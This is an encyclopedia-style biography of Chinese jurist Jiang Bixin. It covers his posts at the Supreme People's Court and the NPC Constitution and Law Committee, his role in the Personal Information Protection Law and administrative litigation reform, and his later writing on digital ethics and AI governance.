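# Jiang Bixin, Chinese judge, administrative law scholar and legislator

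## Education and posts in the courts and the legislature

Jiang Bixin (江必新, born September 1956) is a Chinese jurist who specialises in administrative law, which governs what public authorities may do to people and companies. He spent most of his career at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, rising from assistant judge to vice-president. He later became a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, where he presented revisions of China's 2021 statute on personal data. He has also written on digital government and artificial intelligence. Several of his posts were in the Communist Party rather than the state, and a "vice-president" or "vice-chair" may have less personal power than the title suggests.

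### Training and first years at the court

Jiang comes from Zhijiang, in Hubei province. He joined the Communist Party in August 1975, earned a law degree from Southwest University of Political Science and Law in 1982, and stayed there for a master's degree in Chinese legal history, which he finished in 1985. He began working in January 1985, according to China Justice Observer's short profile *Judge Jiang Bixin(江必新)of China’s Supreme People’s Court*. His first post was assistant judge in the research office of the Supreme People's Court, which drafts general guidance and answers questions of law from lower courts.

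In 1988 he moved to the court's administrative division, which hears administrative litigation, in which people and companies challenge acts of government bodies. During the next five years he also trained at a district court in Beijing and held a temporary post at the Beijing High People's Court. He became a judge of the division in 1993 and its deputy head in 1995. He later headed the division and the office that runs the court's work on state compensation, which is money the state pays for harm caused by unlawful use of official power. From 2001 to 2003, while working at the court, he studied for a doctorate in constitutional and administrative law at Peking University.

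### Vice-president of the Supreme People's Court

The Supreme People's Court sits above the provincial high courts, which sit above the intermediate and basic courts. Under the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国人民法院组织法* (2018), the organic law of the courts, China's courts try criminal, civil and administrative cases. The Supreme People's Court hears appeals from the high courts, reviews death sentences and supervises the lower courts. It also issues judicial interpretations, general rules that guide judges across the country on how to apply a law, so a senior post at the court involves a good deal of rule-making as well as judging.

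The court's vice-presidents are deputies to its president, and each usually takes charge of certain divisions. Jiang was in charge of the administrative divisions. Zhao (2019) reports in *China's Supreme People's Court Appoints New Vice President* that the court normally has five vice-presidents. They are appointed and removed by the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates between the annual sessions of the full congress. Vice-presidents also sit on the judicial committee, a panel of senior judges that discusses the hardest cases and approves judicial interpretations. China Justice Observer lists Jiang as a member of that committee and gives his grade as Grand Justice of the second rank, near the top of the scale for Chinese judges.

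Jiang became a vice-president in December 2002. From 2004 to 2007 he was president of the Hunan High People's Court, the top court of a province in south-central China. He returned to Beijing in December 2007 and became a vice-president again. He therefore probably served two separate terms, although some summaries of his career list one unbroken term from December 2002 to April 2020. Only the Standing Committee's appointment and removal lists could establish the exact dates.

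Such gaps are common for Chinese judges. *Comings & Goings at the Supreme People's Court*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, attributes them to official publicity, which stresses the court as an institution over the individual judge. State news reports cover appointments that need the Standing Committee's approval, but outsiders have to watch the court's website for changes to learn of the others.

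In December 2016 Jiang also became chief judge of the Third Circuit Court, which sits in Nanjing and serves the surrounding eastern provinces. A circuit court in China is a branch of the Supreme People's Court that sits outside Beijing and hears cases from a group of provinces. Its judgments count as judgments of the Supreme People's Court, with no further appeal to Beijing. According to the NPC Yearbook (2014), the Standing Committee appointed the chief judges of the first two circuits, Liu Guixiang and Hu Yunteng, at the end of 2014. Jiang was appointed in the second round, which filled the top posts of the third to sixth circuits.

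### Party posts

Every major state institution in China has a Party leadership group (党组), a small committee of its senior officials who are Party members. The group leads the institution's work, including the choice of people for senior posts. Zhang Jun, the current president of the Supreme People's Court, is also secretary of its group, according to the court's official biography, *Zhang Jun*. Jiang joined this group when he came back from Hunan, where he had been secretary of the provincial court's group, and he became deputy secretary in 2014.

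Only part of the group's work concerns law. A Supreme People's Court Monitor post, on the same page as the blog's later *Some Observations on the Judicial Reform Process*, describes a meeting in March 2020, a few weeks before Jiang left the group, at which members discussed the selection of leaders and the court's staffing quota. A Party body, the Central Staffing Commission, administers such quotas, and according to the blog, it probably also limits how many vice-presidents the court may have. By that account, some senior judges, including Liu Guixiang and Hu Yunteng, became full-time members of the judicial committee so that they could hold a vice-president's rank without filling one of those places.

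The Party also inspects the group. An inspection team spent about two months at the court from September 2019, when Jiang was the group's deputy secretary. In January 2020 it reported that the court was not carrying out the Party's policies well enough and that its system for supervising judges' use of power was incomplete. Supreme People's Court Monitor compared the published summary with those for the national prosecution service and the Ministry of Justice and found much the same language in each, so the criticism is poor evidence about the performance of any one member, including Jiang.

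Jiang was also a member of the 18th Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's internal disciplinary body, and of its standing committee. The commission, whose term ran from 2012 to 2017, investigates Party members, including officials suspected of corruption, and passes evidence of crimes on for prosecution. A vice-president of the highest court therefore helped lead a body whose investigations led to criminal trials. This would be a plain conflict of roles in a system built on a separation of powers, but in China the Party claims leadership over both investigators and courts.

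Shen Deyong, another vice-president of the court, sat on the two previous commissions, and on the standing committee of the first, according to the biographical database China Vitae, so the seat was not a personal distinction for Jiang either. Membership looks more like a link between the court and the commission than an investigator's job, and the short biographies of Jiang mention no case in which he took part.

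He left the Party leadership group in April 2020, at sixty-three. He Rong, a former vice-president of the court who had moved to a Party discipline post in Shaanxi province, took over as deputy secretary. Supreme People's Court Monitor describes her as in charge of the court's day-to-day work, with the rank of a minister. Jiang's share of that work is less certain, since a group can have more than one deputy secretary. The same article describes his departure as retirement and says he had stayed past the usual age, which high-ranking officials can do with special permission. Less senior judges generally have to retire at sixty or soon after. Jiang was already past sixty when he took over the Third Circuit Court.

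Jiang's Party post ended in April 2020. Career summaries give the same date for the end of his vice-presidency and his circuit court post, but it is less certain for those because they were state offices, and leaving them required a separate decision by the Standing Committee.

### How the Constitution and Law Committee works

Jiang's retirement was only from the court. According to his biographies, he was a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee from 2018 to 2023, the years of the 13th National People's Congress (NPC), to which he was also a deputy. Official records show that he held the post in April and August 2021. If the starting date is right, he was both a senior judge and a senior legislator for about two years. The law allowed this because Article 65 of the NPC's *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (1982) bars only members of the NPC Standing Committee from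 judicial office, and a deputy can serve on a special committee without belonging to the Standing Committee.

Wei (2022), in *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC*, counts about 2,950 deputies in the full National People's Congress, which meets once a year, and about 170 members in its Standing Committee, which typically meets every two months. A sixteen-member Council of Chairpersons steers the Standing Committee's business. Ten special committees, each with roughly twenty to thirty members, rank below the council. Most of them deal with one field, such as education or the environment, but bills on every subject pass through the Constitution and Law Committee before the vote. This committee was called the Law Committee until 2018.

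The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the version in force during Jiang's term, lays down the route of a bill through the Standing Committee. Several bodies may propose one, among them the Council of Chairpersons, the State Council (the central government) and the Supreme People's Court. A bill normally gets three readings:

- At the first reading a representative of the sponsor explains the draft, and the members discuss it in groups.
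- The Constitution and Law Committee then goes through the draft article by article in the light of the members' comments and those of ministries, experts and the public. At the second reading it reports on what it has changed and hands over a new text.
- After another round of comment and revision, the committee reports at the third reading on the results of its review. If the members are broadly content, it makes last corrections and the Standing Committee votes. A bill needs the votes of more than half of all members.

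The committee cannot pass a bill, but it influences legislation by revising drafts between readings, when it decides which comments to adopt and how to word them. Not every bill reaches a vote. The Council of Chairpersons may end or postpone deliberation if disagreement over the need for a law has held up a bill for two years, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). The congress amended the procedure in March 2023, as the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) records, but kept the pattern of three readings.

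Professional staff do much of the drafting. The Legislative Affairs Commission, a permanent office under the Standing Committee, employs more than 200 people, according to NPC Observer's *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China’s National Legislature and Its “Invisible Legislators”* (2018). Its director is usually also a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee, so the drafters are represented when the committee settles the text.

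A vice-chair of the NPC Constitution and Law Committee helps to lead its meetings and may present its reports to the Standing Committee. In December 2019 Shen Chunyao, another vice-chair, delivered the committee's report on the draft Civil Code, *全国人民代表大会宪法和法律委员会关于《民法典各分编（草案）》修改情况和《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》编纂情况的汇报* (2019). The committee had spent three days on the draft, with officials from the Supreme People's Court and other bodies attending.

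### The Personal Information Protection Law

Jiang's best-documented legislative work concerns the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general statute on how companies and public bodies may handle personal data. The official gazette text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), comes with the reports from each stage of the bill, two of which name him as presenter.

The Legislative Affairs Commission began drafting in 2018 together with the Party's office for cyberspace affairs. Liu Junchen, a deputy director of the commission, explained the draft to the Standing Committee on 13 October 2020. The core rule of its seventy articles was that anyone processing personal data must first tell people what will happen to it and obtain their consent, with some exceptions. The commission published the draft for comment and circulated it to provinces, ministries, companies and research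 institutes. Staff and committee members also gathered opinions in Beijing, Shenzhen and Hunan. The committee reviewed the text article by article on 1 April 2021 and met again on 20 April.

Jiang presented the resulting changes at the second reading, probably on 26 April, when the committee reported on another bill, the draft Data Security Law. The gazette gives the date as 16 April, which cannot be right because the report mentions the meeting of 20 April.

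Some of the changes tightened general principles, such as by banning the use of coercion to obtain data, and others added new duties. Very large internet platforms would have to set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise their handling of personal data. Companies that used automated systems to target advertising would have to offer an option that did not rely on personal characteristics, or a way to refuse. The committee also proposed that the national cyberspace regulator write special rules for sensitive data and new technologies, including face recognition and artificial intelligence. This would leave those rules to an agency, which can act faster than the legislature.

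The most technical change concerned the burden of proof. Under the first draft, a company that had harmed someone through its handling of data could reduce or escape liability by proving that it was not at fault. Under the revised text, a company that cannot prove it was not at fault must pay damages. The difference matters to claimants because they rarely have access to a company's systems and would struggle to prove negligence from outside.

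Jiang presented the committee's second report on 17 August 2021, at the third reading. In it, the committee responded to complaints about apps that collect too much data and about what Chinese consumers call "big-data swindling of regulars" (大数据杀熟), in which a seller uses software to work out what price a known customer will accept and charges accordingly. The committee proposed banning the use of automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices or other terms. It also proposed treating all data about children under fourteen as sensitive and letting people move their data between services on conditions set by the regulator.

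In April the committee proposed that the close relatives of a dead person take over that person's rights over the data. Some members and experts objected that relatives should need a good reason and should respect the wishes of the deceased. Under the August text, relatives can therefore use these rights only for their own lawful and legitimate interests, and any arrangement the person made while alive takes precedence.

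Another amendment added the words "in accordance with the Constitution" to the first article, and they appear in the official English version, the NPC Standing Committee's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Supporters of the change had cited the constitution's provisions on human rights, personal dignity and the privacy of correspondence. The phrase ties the statute to those provisions but does not give anyone a new claim in court.

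Members discussed the text on the afternoon of 17 August, and the committee met that evening to review their comments. In its final report, dated 19 August and printed without a presenter's name, the committee added a right to sue a company that refuses a request to see, copy or correct one's data. The Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August, and it took effect on 1 November 2021.

The reports do not show how much of this was Jiang's own doing, because they attribute each proposal to the committee as a whole, usually after noting who had asked for it. His career spent on lawsuits against the government would have suited him to questions of proof and remedy, but committee members, local authorities, experts and companies had requested the change to the burden of proof, which also followed the Civil Code. The evidence shows only that he was the official who answered for the text before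 the Standing Committee.

Evidence of Jiang's role is even thinner for the Data Security Law, which the Standing Committee passed on 10 June 2021. The law covers all kinds of data, with an emphasis on national security. Liu Junchen introduced that bill too, on 28 June 2020, according to the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021). NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists three later reports, dated 26 April, 7 June and 10 June 2021, but does not name who delivered them. Jiang was a vice-chair in those months, so the bill passed through his committee, but no confirmed record shows him presenting it.

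## Administrative law, as judge and as scholar

When Jiang moved to the administrative division of the Supreme People's Court in 1988, China had no general statute on lawsuits against the government. The National People's Congress passed the Administrative Litigation Law in April 1989 by 2,662 votes to three, with 23 abstentions (Rotermund, *Judicial Control of Administrative Actions under the Revised Administrative Litigation Law*, 2024). The law took effect only in October 1990, because courts first had to set up administrative divisions and train judges. A former vice-president of Beijing's high court recalled in Beijing Review (2014) that some officials announced they would "never sit in a defendant's chair". Jiang learned administrative law while the courts were still developing it, and much of his work as a judge and scholar concerns this statute.

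### How a lawsuit against the government works

Under the law as the NPC Standing Committee revised it in 2014, people may sue over an official decision if it targets them or if they otherwise have an interest in it. A grocer, for example, may sue if a county's market regulator revokes her licence on the ground that she sold expired food. The older wording referred only to people who believed that an official act had infringed their rights. Shirade writes in *中国行政訴訟法の改正条文等について* that courts that did not want a case exploited the lack of an objective test to turn plaintiffs away.

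She can challenge the revocation because it is a decision about a particular person. If the county had issued a notice telling the regulator to close every grocery with a food violation, she could not sue over the notice alone, but could ask the court to examine it as part of her own case. He Haibo's *How Much Progress Can Legislation Bring?* (2018) describes this as one of several limits that survived the revision. Civil servants, for instance, still cannot sue over their dismissal. But the revision did extend protection beyond personal and property rights to other lawful interests, and it let courts hear disputes over government contracts.

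The shop owner may go straight to court or first ask the county government to reconsider the regulator's decision. Before 2014, upholding the decision was safer for the government, because it became the defendant in a later lawsuit only if it had changed the decision. The revised law makes the reviewing government a defendant either way. By 2016, the share of reconsideration decisions in the applicant's favour had doubled to 16.8%, according to He Haibo's figures.

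If she sues, the court has to take her complaint and give her a dated receipt. If it cannot tell at once whether the complaint meets the conditions, it has seven days to decide. She can appeal against a refusal. At the trial, the regulator has to prove the facts and the legal basis of its decision. Its head or a deputy head should attend, and if neither can, it must send a member of staff, not just an outside lawyer. Her shop normally stays closed in the meantime, although the court can suspend the revocation if it would do irreparable damage.

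The judges then examine whether the revocation was lawful: whether the regulator had the power to make it, had the facts right and followed the required procedure. The 1989 law gave them little say over how an agency used its discretion. Since 2014 they can also overturn a decision that is "obviously improper", which might help the shop owner if the regulator usually just fines shops for a first offence. If she wins, several outcomes are possible:

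- The court can revoke the decision, after which the regulator may start again and make a new one.
- It can substitute a lighter penalty for an obviously improper one.
- It can declare the decision illegal but leave it in force, for example where revoking it would badly damage the public interest.
- It can declare the decision void if the fault is serious and plain, as when the body that made it had no authority to do so.

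The first outcome can be a hollow victory, since the new decision may be as bad as the old one. He Haibo mentions a dispute that produced twenty-eight judgments and rulings in ten years without being resolved.

If the regulator ignores the judgment, the court can fine its head 50 to 100 yuan a day, about seven to fourteen US dollars. It can also take the money the regulator owes from its bank account, publicise the refusal, detain the officials responsible and, in serious cases, refer them for prosecution. He Haibo thinks that publicity, together with a formal recommendation to the agency's superiors, may work better in the Chinese system than the harsher measures. Before the revision, a provincial land department in Shaanxi that had lost a case over a mining licence called a meeting of several departments to reject the judgment. A police bureau in Tianjin had still not paid five million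 yuan in compensation twelve years after a court ordered it to.

### State compensation

The shop owner may also want money for the harm an unlawful closure did to her. The State Compensation Law of 1994 governs such claims. *中国行政訴訟法の改正論議に関する考察* (上拂耕生, 2013) describes it as one of a series of statutes on official power that followed the 1989 law. State compensation covers wrongful convictions as well as administrative acts, and Jiang headed the court's office in this field.

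*Govt pledges support and security for entrepreneurs* (Cao, 2019) describes a claim of the second kind, brought by a Henan businessman named Zhao. Prosecutors appealed against his conviction in September 2016, citing errors and a lack of evidence. The provincial high court sent the case back for retrial about six months later, and the convictions of Zhao and his company were overturned in 2018. A court in the city of Xinxiang registered his compensation claim that November. A person in his position must get the conviction overturned before claiming compensation, so the remedy depends on courts being willing to admit their own mistakes.

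### Rules written by the court

The 1989 law left many questions open, and the Supreme People's Court answered them through judicial interpretations. It issued 115 articles of guidance in 1991, replaced them with a 98-article interpretation in 2000, and added rules on evidence in 2002. Jiang's posts in the administrative division put him close to the drafting, but the judicial committee adopts interpretations collectively, so the texts do not show which provisions were his.

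The interpretation of 2000 widened the law in plaintiffs' favour. Under the 1989 law the shop owner would have had three months to sue, but the interpretation gave her longer if the regulator had failed to tell her about that deadline. It also drew on judgments in which courts had protected interests the statute did not mention, such as the right to education. Jiang analysed the interpretation in a 2001 *China Legal Science* article whose title describes judicial interpretation as contributing to administrative law theory.

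From 2000, the court's interpretations also began to give judges the power to examine the general documents on which agencies base their decisions. Yu Jun and Zhang Wen (2016), in *行政规范性文件司法审查权的实效性考察*, studied fourteen such cases from the court's official gazette and found the power largely ineffective. They attribute this partly to doubts about whether the court could create such a power for itself, which the 2014 revision settled by writing it into the statute. Their other explanation, which is harder to address through legislation, is that Chinese courts work as a hierarchy that carries out policy, and judges inside it have little reason to question a government document. The fourteen cases are a small and selected group, but the court chose them for its own gazette, where one would expect to find the power at its strongest.

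Jiang's part in the 2014 revision is easier to trace, though not in full. The Supreme People's Court drafted its own version of the amendments, and its Party leadership group twice sent opinions to the Legislative Affairs Commission, whose staff wrote the bill. Jiang was the group member in charge of administrative cases, so he very probably helped shape these opinions. They are confidential, but He Haibo directs readers who want to know the court's position to its judges' publications, beginning with two by Jiang: a 2005 book with Cai Xiaoxue on eleven questions about amending the law, and a 2013 article.

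The Supreme People's Court got some of the changes it wanted. An early draft let provincial high courts assign cases to courts in other districts only at the lowest level and only at first instance. The court objected to both limits, and the legislature removed them.

After the law passed, Jiang helped explain it to other judges. A 27-article interpretation took effect with the revised law in May 2015, and he edited a guide to it with Shao Changmao. On 7 February 2018 he presented a fuller interpretation to the press and took questions. One article covered development zones, special business districts whose legal status had confused courts and plaintiffs. It specified whether a plaintiff should sue the zone's management, one of its departments or the local government that had set it up.

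### What Jiang wanted to change

The Legislative Affairs Commission summed up the old law's failings as "three difficulties": getting a case registered, getting it properly decided and getting the judgment enforced. He Haibo illustrates the first by comparing France, where administrative courts heard about 190,000 cases a year for some sixty million people, with China, where all courts together accepted 141,880 such cases in 2014. For the second, he reports that the share of first-instance cases won by plaintiffs had fallen from about 20% in the law's early years to around 8%.

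Jiang's *Improvement of the Administrative Litigation System from a Macroscopic Perspective*, which appeared in English in 2014, argued that the law no longer served its purpose because legislators had written it for a planned economy, and that it now offered too little remedy, cost litigants too much and left courts unable to do their job. He proposed stronger remedies, lower costs, better resolution of disputes, more effective lawsuits and better drafting. He did not blame the agencies alone, and also proposed safeguards against judges who neglect or abuse their powers.

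The proposal about resolving disputes touches on a scholarly disagreement. The old law banned mediation, so judges practised what they called "coordination", which often meant persuading the plaintiff to withdraw. Withdrawals reached 57% of cases in 1997 and 50% in 2012. He Haibo thinks judges resorted to coordination because they lacked the backing to decide according to law, and says that most plaintiffs gained little from it. Zhang Zhiyuan, in *中国行政诉讼中的府院互动*, views contacts between courts and governments more favourably. He says they have helped settle disputes and improve the courts' working conditions, but admits that they have lacked proper rules and calls for more openness. The 2014 revision allowed mediation wherever an agency has discretion, and by 2016 withdrawals had fallen to 20%.

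Jiang's boldest proposal was a separate system of administrative courts. He set out the grounds for it and a design in another 2013 article, in *Administrative Law Review*. Ma Huaide (2014) argued for the same goal in *Building an Administrative Court as a Goal of Administrative Judicial System Reform*, saying that litigation was failing to settle a growing number of disputes and that this led to a high rate of appeals and complaints.

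An experiment in Taizhou, Zhejiang, gives the idea some support. For a year, the city's courts sent cases against one county's agencies to the court of a neighbouring county, and the government lost 62.5% of them. The national win rate for plaintiffs has always been far lower. One city's results in one year cannot show what a national system would achieve, but they suggest that many plaintiffs were losing because of where their cases were heard.

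The legislature kept the existing administrative divisions. It moved cases against county governments up to intermediate courts and allowed more transfers between districts, which left room for specialised courts later. Rotermund calls the revision conservative because it added detail within the old framework and left the structure of the courts alone. Registration improved most, with new cases rising by 55% in 2015, to 220,398. The plaintiffs' win rate rose more slowly, to 13.4% in 2016, and courts dismissed 22% of cases that year without ruling on their substance. Some of those dismissals were to be expected, since easier registration also let in weak and repetitive complaints.

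### Private business and wrongful convictions

On 12 March 2019, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, Jiang answered reporters' questions about the treatment of private companies. Xinhua, the state news agency, published his answers under a headline with a promise to make the law an "amulet" for private firms. Wang Jiayi (2019) included his answers in *一拨拨利好惠及民营经济*, a round-up of officials' remarks for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao.

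Jiang promised a greater effort to correct wrongful convictions and said that courts must acquit where there is doubt. He named several kinds of case for close attention:

- charges often brought against entrepreneurs, such as contract fraud and misuse of company funds;
- cases in which a business had invested away from home and might face a court that favoured local interests;
- cases that arose because a plan, a policy or a local leader had changed.

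He also said that courts must stop officials from using criminal law to interfere in economic disputes, and that administrative lawsuits should supervise agencies and support them in their duties. These were also the court's policies. That same morning, its president had given private firms' rights a prominent place in his annual report for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Judge Highlights Rights of Private Firms for 2019* (2019). Jiang had made similar promises in an interview with China Daily the previous November.

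Both the policy and the problem outlasted his time at the court. According to the court's 2024 report, courts had reheard 42 wrongful convictions related to property rights. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *What’s New in the 2024 Supreme People’s Court report to the National People’s Congress?* pairs this figure with reports that some local authorities still pursue cases for profit, jail entrepreneurs and confiscate their assets. Jiang returned to the subject in a May 2025 interview with China City News (Sun, 2025), praising the new Private Economy Promotion Law for tackling hidden barriers to fair competition.

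### How far a court under Party leadership can check the government

In the official view, Party leadership and judicial review support each other. Zhang Zhiyuan (2022) takes this position in *以习近平法治思想引领行政审判制度新发展*, writing that courts should follow the Party's leadership throughout administrative trials and that they exercise their power independently with the support of Party committees. On this account, the Party gives judges the backing they need against stubborn agencies.

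The history of the 2014 revision partly supports this. The NPC Standing Committee planned an amendment in 2003 and again in 2008, but did not pass one until the Party leadership took up legal reform after 2012. But He Haibo also describes a "regression" after 2006, when Zhou Yongkang was the Party's security chief. Officials in those years stressed the Party's "absolute leadership" and pressed courts to mediate instead of giving judgment. The Party's support strengthened the courts when its policy favoured them, but judges could not hold it to that policy.

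Rotermund explains that lower courts face pressure because a court's president usually ranks below the head of the government at the same level, and local governments long decided the court's budget. In 2014 the Party promised to move control of court staff and funding to the provinces, which would reduce local governments' influence. Party representatives can still intervene in individual cases, and courts cannot review the Party's actions. If a county Party committee had ordered the campaign that closed the grocery, the owner could sue the regulator but not the committee.

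Her chances would also depend on the kind of campaign. In *司法如何影响政策过程？*, Xiang Miao and Yu Jianxing (2022) compared two localities where people had sued over the demolition of illegal buildings, a priority of the provincial leadership. Courts tended to side with the government when the work was a special political priority and to hold it to the law when the work was routine. A judge described much the same bargain to He Haibo, in which the judge's court unconditionally supported the local government's "central task" and in return expected the government to respect its rulings in other cases.

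## Digital governance and artificial intelligence in the later writing

In 2024, four years after he left the Supreme People's Court's Party leadership group, Jiang published two articles on how China should govern digital technology, one with Liu Zhuoquan on ethics and one with Wang Xin on Digital China, the official programme for digitising the country's economy, government and society. All three listed Hunan University Law School as their affiliation. Both articles are far more general than Jiang's work on administrative litigation. They also seem to conflict, because Jiang and Liu stress the limits of law, while Jiang and Wang call for a complete body of it.

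### From court and legislature to the university

The Supreme People's Court was already digitising its work while Jiang was a vice-president. In 2017 it issued an opinion on speeding up the building of "smart courts", and a five-year plan for court information systems covered 2019 to 2023. In a smart court, people can conduct a lawsuit online from filing to trial, using big data, cloud computing and AI, according to the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *What is behind China's Smart Courts* (2020). Some courts also put robots in their service halls to answer visitors' questions. Jiang was in charge of administrative cases, and his position as vice-president does not by itself show that he shaped the programme.

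Jiang's work involved technology more directly in 2021, when he presented revisions of the personal data bill. That year he also published an article on Xi Jinping's legal doctrine, *习近平法治思想与法治中国建设*. He signed it as a professor at Central South University's law school, so he had an academic post before his time in the legislature ended. Central South University and Hunan University are both in Changsha, where Jiang had headed the provincial high court.

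By 2024 many Chinese legal scholars were writing about digital technology. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, call the subject an academic fashion. They say scholars first studied smart courts and the use of AI in judging, then turned to privacy, platforms and algorithms as the legislature worked on the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Jiang had held office in both the courts and the legislature. Song and Zhao also report a complaint that the field produces "academic bubbles" because its authors neglect basic legal theory.

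### A system of digital ethics

In 2024, Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan published *On the construction of a digital ethical system* in Central South University's social science journal. By digital ethics they mean norms of conduct for digital technology and AI that work alongside law. In the abstract, they write that this technology has a "dual nature" and can both help and harm, that law and conventional ways of governing have limits, and that digital technology also severely challenges traditional ethics. The last point is presumably why they want to build a new ethical system rather than just remind people of the old one.

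They do not spell out the limits of law in the abstract, but other scholars do. Mei Xiaying (2025), a law professor in Beijing, writes in *人工智能立法的基本问题* that law responds to technology late and only in part. Suppose a company sells a tool that makes fake videos of real people. A court can order the company to pay a victim, but usually only after a fake video has spread. A designer who asks beforehand whether the tool should accept a stranger's photograph may prevent the harm.

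Jiang and Liu write that building the system requires rule-makers to balance five relationships. The abstract names only the one between norms and development, where strict rules may hold back useful technology and loose ones may let harm through. They also want "substantive participation" by everyone with a stake. For example, if a housing estate planned to install face-recognition gates, the residents would need a real say in the decision, along with the supplier and the property manager.

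Jiang and Liu want the rules to cover the whole chain, which probably means everyone from a product's developer to the organisation that uses it. They also call for standardised design of all the relevant elements. Standards would help because an inspector can check whether a company has recorded the source of its data in a required format more easily than whether it has been "fair".

Ethical review would cover an AI system's full life cycle, which Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026), in *智能之治*, list as design, research, training, deployment, use, updating and withdrawal. Reviewing only the design would miss problems that appear later, such as a hospital still using a diagnostic program after its mix of patients has changed.

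Jiang and Liu's proposed life-cycle review and whole-chain rules are close to what was already in official norms. In 2021 a national committee of experts issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, a set of norms meant to bring ethics into the full life cycle of AI. It contains six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, and eighteen specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

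Their more distinctive idea is to start from "meta-rules" (元规则), a term that ordinarily means basic rules for making and applying other rules. The pursuit of goodness, truth and beauty would guide the system, and the concrete rules derived from its abstract principles could vary by period, subject, environment and field. Medical software and video games could then have different rules based on the same principles. Goodness could support a duty to avoid harm, and truth could support a ban on deceptive videos, but it is less clear what beauty would require of a program that decides who gets a loan.

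The abstract leaves open who would apply these rules and what would happen to someone who broke them.

### Digital China and the four systems

*以习近平法治思想引领数字中国建设* (Jiang and Wang Xin, 2024) is about guiding the Digital China programme with Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law, the official name for Xi's statements on legal matters. It was the first article in an issue of 数字法治 (Digital Rule of Law), a journal from the People's Court Press, which is the Supreme People's Court's publishing house. The programme is older than its current plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in February 2023, as Jia Yu (2024) notes in *论数字法院*, an article on digital courts.

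According to the abstract, Xi's statements on Digital China cover the digital economy, digital government, digital society, "digital ecological civilisation" and digital culture. Jiang and Wang want four systems to support the programme. In the usual Chinese sense of the terms, these are:

- a complete system of legal norms, meaning the statutes and regulations themselves;
- an efficient system of implementation, through which agencies and courts apply those norms;
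- a strict system of supervision over people who hold public power;
- a strong system of guarantees, meaning the political leadership, trained staff and money that the rest of the work needs.

Jiang and Wang apply an existing scheme to a new subject. The Party's Central Committee had used the same four headings, with the same adjectives, in its 2014 decision on the rule of law, which also included a fifth heading for the Party's internal regulations. Supervision is the part closest to Jiang's earlier career, because lawsuits against the government are one way of supervising officials.

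### Reading an article on Xi's legal thought

Articles of this kind organize a leader's speeches and instructions into a system and apply it to a particular field. In its introduction to a Chinese article on the place of Xi's legal thought in Marxist theory, the translation project Interpret: China describes a "Party-state push" to make that thought a core part of official ideology. Academic journals regularly publish such work. Chen Baifeng (2025) published *习近平法治思想中的依法治网理论*, on governing the internet by law, in a journal section reserved for scholarly explanation of Xi's legal thought, and a major state research grant supported the project.

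A year before Jiang and Wang, Zhou Shangjun (2023) had grouped Xi's statements on digital law in *习近平法治思想的数字法治观* under the digital economy, digital government, the governance of society and international cooperation over the internet. Three of Jiang and Wang's five fields match Zhou's domestic headings. Jiang and Wang add culture and the environment, and leave out international cooperation.

Such an article is therefore weak evidence of its author's private views. Praise for Xi's ideas reveals little, because an author who disagreed with them would be unlikely to choose this form or be able to publish the disagreement in it. The author's choice of material and proposals can be better evidence, especially if others writing in the same form would probably have left them out. Jiang's earlier call for separate administrative courts meets that test, unlike the four systems, because it was specific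 and the legislature did not adopt it.

In his 2021 article, Jiang listed protecting rights and restraining power among the elements of Xi's doctrine, alongside Party leadership and service to the "overall interests" of Party and state. He had spent decades as a judge working on lawsuits against officials and may well have included restraining power because he cared about it, but the phrase is also standard in official writing.

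The ethics article leaves more room for personal views, since neither its title nor its abstract invokes Xi. But Jiang wrote each of the two 2024 articles with a colleague, and the bylines do not show who contributed which idea, so Liu may have devised the meta-rules or Wang chosen the five fields.

### Whether digital ethics can work without law

The two articles conflict less than they appear to. A country can have a complete set of laws and still need people to behave well in situations that the law does not cover or is slow to address. Official doctrine also allows for both law and ethics. Jiang's 2021 article lists the combination of rule by law with rule by virtue (以德治国) among the features of Xi's thought, and Chen pairs law with virtue in the same way for the internet. An ethical code for AI could therefore be part of the programme that Jiang and Wang describe.

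People harmed by a company that ignores an ethical standard may have no remedy if the standard has no legal force. If the legislature made the standard binding, it would become law, with the slowness that Jiang and Liu wanted ethics to make up for. Their call for institutions and standards suggests that they expect more than voluntary good conduct, but the abstract does not explain where ethics should stop and law begin.

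In *On the Legal Governance of Digital Ethics*, Peng Chengxin (2026), a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that digital ethics cannot be carried out without legal institutions, and that digital law lacks legitimacy without basic ethics. He wants legislators to make promoting good an explicit aim of their statutes. He would also require those who develop or use algorithms to disclose and explain them, including their likely effects on people's rights.

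Peng also differs from Jiang and Liu, who think the technology severely challenges traditional ethics. He thinks that online and offline society share the same basic values, and that the ethical risks come from violating an old principle, respect for each person's equality and freedom. If he is right, China has less need for a new system built from meta-rules and more need for legal duties that put familiar values into effect.

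Mei gives a reason why such duties might be hard to write. Even the developers of a deep-learning system cannot fully trace the calculations behind its results, and Mei argues that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until someone solves this "black box" problem. A law that required a full explanation might be impossible for any company to obey. An ethical code with the same requirement would have the same problem, so this difficulty is not a reason to prefer ethics to law.

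Peng has the stronger case on enforcement, but Jiang and Liu's approach can take effect sooner, because a committee can publish ethical norms before legislators agree on a statute, as has already happened in China. Shen and Liu (2022), in *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, describe a movement from soft law, which guides conduct without binding anyone, to hard law. The life-cycle idea has moved partway towards hard law. It appeared in the ethical norms of 2021, and Fu, Chang and Su report that the outline of China's current five-year plan calls for a system to manage AI risks over the full life cycle, though a victim cannot rely on a plan in court as they could on a statute.

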